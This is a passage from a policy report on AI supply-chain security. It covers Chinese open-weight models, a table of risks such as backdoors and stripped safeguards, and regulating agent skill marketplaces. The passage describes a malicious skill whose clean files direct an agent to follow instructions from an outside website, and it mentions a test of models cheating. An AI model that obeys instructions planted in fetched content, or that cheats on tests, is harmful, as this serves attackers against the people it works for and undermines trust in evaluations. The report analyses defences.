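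People often discuss these two risks together because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, stresses that China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese AI companies to cooperate with the government's intelligence work, and warns that users' code and business plans could end up in systems that Chinese security services can access. That is a good reason not to send confidential data to a service run by a Chinese company. The concern doesn't apply to Chinese weights on the invoice company's own server, which are safer in this respect than a closed Chinese model because they can't send anything to Beijing by themselves.

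Other risks come from how the developer trains the model. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The model would have this fault even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private, and running the model on an American server doesn't fix it.

| Risk | Does it depend on the country? | Does it depend on open weights? |
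|---|---|---|
| A foreign government reads the deployer's data | Yes, if a company there runs the model | No, and running the weights locally avoids it |
| The model writes worse code on political topics | Yes, through its training | No |
| The model contains a backdoor | Partly, since a hostile state has more reason to plant one | Partly, since more people can alter the model and pass it on |
| A government cuts off access | Any government can do this to hosted models | Open weights reduce the risk |
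| Someone removes the safeguards | No | Yes |
| Nobody can withdraw a faulty model | No | Yes |

The distinction matters for the committees' proposals. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the two chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing. They also want government agencies to use the resulting models. This would reduce dependence on China, but a strong American open-weight model would be as useful to an attacker as a Chinese one. The committees cite the South Korean breaches as a warning about Chinese AI, but most of that warning applies to capable open models and hacking tools from any country.

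Testing individual models would deal with both kinds of risk more directly. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Deployers would benefit from similar assessments of American models, because an open model from the American company Nvidia was among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test.

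### Making marketplaces responsible for skills

None of these rules for models would have stopped AIR's skill, which worked with whatever model the agent used. App stores check new apps, remove harmful ones and require publishers to identify themselves, and a government could make skill marketplaces do the same. The Drupal founder asks only that sites distributing models tell users where a file came from and make sure nobody has changed it.

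Neither version would have caught AIR's skill when it arrived, because the files were clean and AIR could have given its real name. The marketplace would have had to keep checking the outside page, or refuse any skill that tells an agent to follow instructions from a website. A ban would also exclude legitimate skills that send the agent to up-to-date documentation. A fair compromise might be to allow links only to sites the marketplace has approved, though someone would have to maintain the list.

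Identity checks would help more against mass campaigns. Koi attributed 335 malicious skills on ClawHub to a single campaign, which would have been harder to run if each new account had required a verified person. But checks don't help when an attacker takes over a real developer's account, as happened to some TrojanPony victims. Checks would also drive away volunteers who prefer not to give their names. The invoice company's supplier-query skill came from a pseudonymous account, and most pseudonymous authors probably mean no harm.

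Removing a skill from a marketplace is less effective than removing an app from a phone's app store, which can stay connected to every installed copy. A skill is a folder, so the copies on users' machines keep working after the marketplace deletes its own, unless the harness checks for withdrawn skills. A duty to remove skills would therefore have to cover harnesses as well, and volunteers maintain many of those.

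Reviewing every skill would also take a lot of work. Li and colleagues counted 33,692 new skills across public sites on the busiest day in April. At ten minutes each, about 700 people would need to work eight hours to review that day's skills. Reviewers would have much less to do if they concentrated on the skills that people install most. The top 1% of ClawHub's skills, roughly 670 of them, account for about a fifth of downloads, and one person could read them all in about three weeks at that pace. Reviewers would have to check each update too, because an attacker can add the malicious part later, as the one who cloned Paperclip did.

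A duty that begins at a certain number of installs would spare small marketplaces and authors with few users, but it would miss targeted attacks on a few people. If the rules became too strict, authors could go back to sharing skills through GitHub or by email.

### What a national rule can reach

The US government can't make Moonshot or Z.ai test a model before publishing it in China. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too.

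China may restrict its models for its own reasons. FDD (2026), a think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, describes a debate in China about export controls on AI models, prompted partly by concern about how capable the best ones have become. Such controls could slow the spread of dangerous models, but they wouldn't affect weights that are already public. They would also disrupt the plans of deployers who had expected to use the next version.

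The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Persuasion avoids having to enforce a ban on files that anyone can copy, but companies will probably keep choosing Chinese models as long as they are cheaper.

A country has much more control over businesses on its own territory. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department set security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. A government could go further by requiring hosting companies to identify their customers and look for signs of misuse, whichever country a model came from. The invoice company could satisfy an identity check in minutes. A criminal could rent from a host abroad, but that takes effort and may cost more.

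Rules for hosting companies work best for models as large as GLM-5.3, which few people can run without renting data-centre hardware. These rules can't cover smaller models that people run on their own computers, and open-weight models of a given size keep getting more capable.
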